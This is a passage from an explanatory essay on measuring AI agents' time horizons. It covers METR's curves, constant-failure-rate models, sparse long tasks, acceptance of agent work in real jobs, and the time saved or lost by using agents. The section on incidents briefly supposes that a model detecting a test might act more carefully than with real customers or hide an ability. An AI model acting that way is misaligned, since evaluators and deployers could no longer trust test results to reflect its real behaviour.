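| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve, $\beta = 1$ | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's curve, $\beta = 0.6$ | 1.6 hours | 27 seconds |

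The data give Ord's model some support. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry tried curves from survival statistics, which treat failure as an event that can happen at any point during a task. They predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's own curve. However, these curves allow the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, so their accuracy is only weak evidence that the rate is constant.

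The ratio between the two horizons that METR reports is a sharper test. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, about a tenth. Part of the discrepancy comes from the shape of METR's curve, which can fit agents' occasional failures on seemingly trivial tasks only by becoming shallower everywhere. When Barry changed the data so that Claude succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, much closer to Ord's 32%. A constant rate may therefore describe tasks that take hours fairly well, but it misses the occasional failures on very short tasks that determine a 99% horizon.

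Length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's results for 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the chance of success depended only on task length and the runs were independent.

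The 14-minute figure could therefore be too low or too high. A user who can recognise the kinds of task an agent always solves can trust it with much longer jobs. But if 2% of tasks at every length are beyond the agent, it has no 99% horizon.

### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 of these take people 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and researchers estimated the rest. Barry calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The longest listed times are probably overestimates more often than underestimates, which would make the horizons of the best models look too long. Barry roughly estimates that those horizons should be reduced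 by about 30%, but anything from no reduction to 60% is possible.

METR's long tasks could not measure Claude Opus 4.6's abilities precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in METR's collection was longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end of that interval. Of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counts as longer than 8 hours, Claude solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Excluding the tasks that METR had published cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning problems on which Claude did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. From May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

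The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for errors in the human times. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR switched to the larger collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

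A measured 99% horizon would be much more useful to the airline than one extrapolated from a curve. Nobody has measured one, and Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains why in a note for METR. The measurement would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which matches the 299 runs without a failure needed to support a claim of 99% reliability. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or wrongly graded. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

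Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of labor. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At that rate, 300 tasks of 16 hours each would take 19,200 hours of skilled work, or nearly ten years for one full-time employee.

### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by estimating every task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then comparing difficulty with human time. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible one:

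$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and the function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's version is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line.

The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for these models than a two-minute one. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on every measure Nguyen and Fithian used.

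This matters less for current models. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they worry about future, longer tasks, because $f$ may not stay straight beyond a day. If difficulty levels off there, agents could jump from one-day to one-week horizons with little real improvement.

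Outside METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a person is a worse guide to whether a model can do it. Kwa notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it. At the airline's chat desk, an agent fails because it overlooks a fare rule or a saved note, and a five-minute request can contain as many of those as a long one. The airline would therefore learn very little about this work from a horizon measured on software tasks.

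### METR's November update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update's new collection of tasks includes some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon to reach only about 24 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours by September,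 when GPT-6 Astra came out. That roughly matches the reported working week, though the tasks changed in between and the 12-hour figure was uncertain.

Models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error on problems that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, but can't easily train them this way to choose a research direction. Two kinds of task are weak evidence for a general claim about judgement, but assessments of agents at real jobs suggest the same.

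### Would anyone accept the work?

Software maintainers want code that not only passes SWE-bench's tests but is also readable and follows the project's conventions. They rejected half the SWE-bench-passing patches they reviewed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the same share held for an agent that passes 80% of tasks, maintainers would accept its work unchanged on only 40%. But maintainers also reject patches written by people, so the agent's rejection rate should be compared with theirs. A rejected patch may also need only a few minutes of tidying.

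Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The share of jobs they completed acceptably may be much lower, as it was for TravelPlanner's plans. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a single, unusual employer, but this is strong evidence that a model can have a top benchmark score without producing work that an employer would accept unchanged.

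*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives figures on agents in OpenAI's own research. According to an account of these figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Results varied widely around this average, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

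Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this kind of data with benchmark results. For the same models, the 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the observed horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but it is probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, Naam estimated the benchmark side of the comparison with a formula that converts Epoch's index into METR horizons, rather than measuring it directly. Second, some real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible, and an agent completes 85% of the others. Its overall success rate is 76.5%, below the 80% mark, although it would pass on a benchmark with only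 possible tasks.

If agents at OpenAI complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, Ord's model, with its constant failure rate, would put their 80% horizon at around 50 minutes. That is four times the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply. The 46% and 12-minute figures may not cover the same tasks. But if they do, agents at OpenAI fail many short jobs for reasons unrelated to length, much as they do in METR's tests.

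### Time saved and time lost

A person who uses an agent has to write instructions, wait, and check the result. Suppose a job takes a developer $h$ hours alone, instructing and checking the agent takes $c$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the developer redoes every failed job from scratch, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,h$$

The agent saves time only if $c$, the time spent instructing it and checking its work, is less than $p\,h$, its success rate multiplied by the time the job takes without it. For a one-hour job with a 50% success rate, the expected total is 45 minutes if instructing and checking take 15 minutes, but 70 minutes if they take 40. The same agent can therefore speed up one developer and slow down another, and you can't tell from its benchmark score which will happen.

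A controlled trial can measure the result directly by comparing developers' times with and without AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* describes a METR trial in which models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. Current models are far better, so the figure can't be used to estimate how AI affects developers' speed today. The trial still shows that agents can score well on coding benchmarks without saving experienced people any time.

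More recent evidence from inside companies is favourable but less controlled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments. Models, staff habits and projects changed over the same months, so these records can't isolate the agents' effect as a trial could.

### Incidents, and agents that recognise a test

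Incidents can reveal failures that no evaluator thought to test. Air Canada learned about its chatbot's false promise from a customer's complaint, and METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But incident reports, like counts of how often staff rescue an agent, leave out failures that nobody noticed and don't show how often an agent fails.

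A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Chats in which customers of an invented airline politely give all their details at once don't look much like real ones. A model that noticed this might follow the fare rules more carefully than it would with real customers, or hide an ability it would use elsewhere. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the difference, because the model could detect the test every time. An airline using the model would have to compare the test runs with a sample of real chats.

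### Too generous or too harsh?

Benchmarks may make agents look more useful than they are. Designers choose tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and these tasks are also the easiest to train on. Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can be used for training, so a benchmark overestimates real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

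Benchmarks may instead understate what agents contribute, because in real work people guide them and repair their mistakes. In the one-hour job above, suppose the developer can fix a failed attempt in 20 minutes instead of starting again. With 15 minutes of instructing and checking, the expected time falls from 45 minutes to 25, although the agent's success rate is still 50%. People can also make a long job easier by specifying it precisely. Cotra lists a web browser and a C compiler among the projects that agents have written. Each would take a person weeks or months, while the longest measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours.

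OpenAI's statements fit both readings. In September, it said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, it reported that agents working without help completed fewer than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. The September statement describes the most that agents can do with guidance, rather than how often they succeed alone.

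The first reading is safer for an airline that wants an agent to act unsupervised, because evidence from Epoch, OpenAI and the SWE-bench maintainers suggests that the agent will do worse on real requests than on tidy ones. The second reading applies to the airline's programmers, who can inspect a patch before they use it, but only if checking and repairing the patch takes less time than writing one themselves. Cotra suspects that very long projects may eventually depend less on any one agent's horizon, since people already divide them into pieces that take a few weeks at most. But Cotra also estimates that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months, and that work requires judgement.
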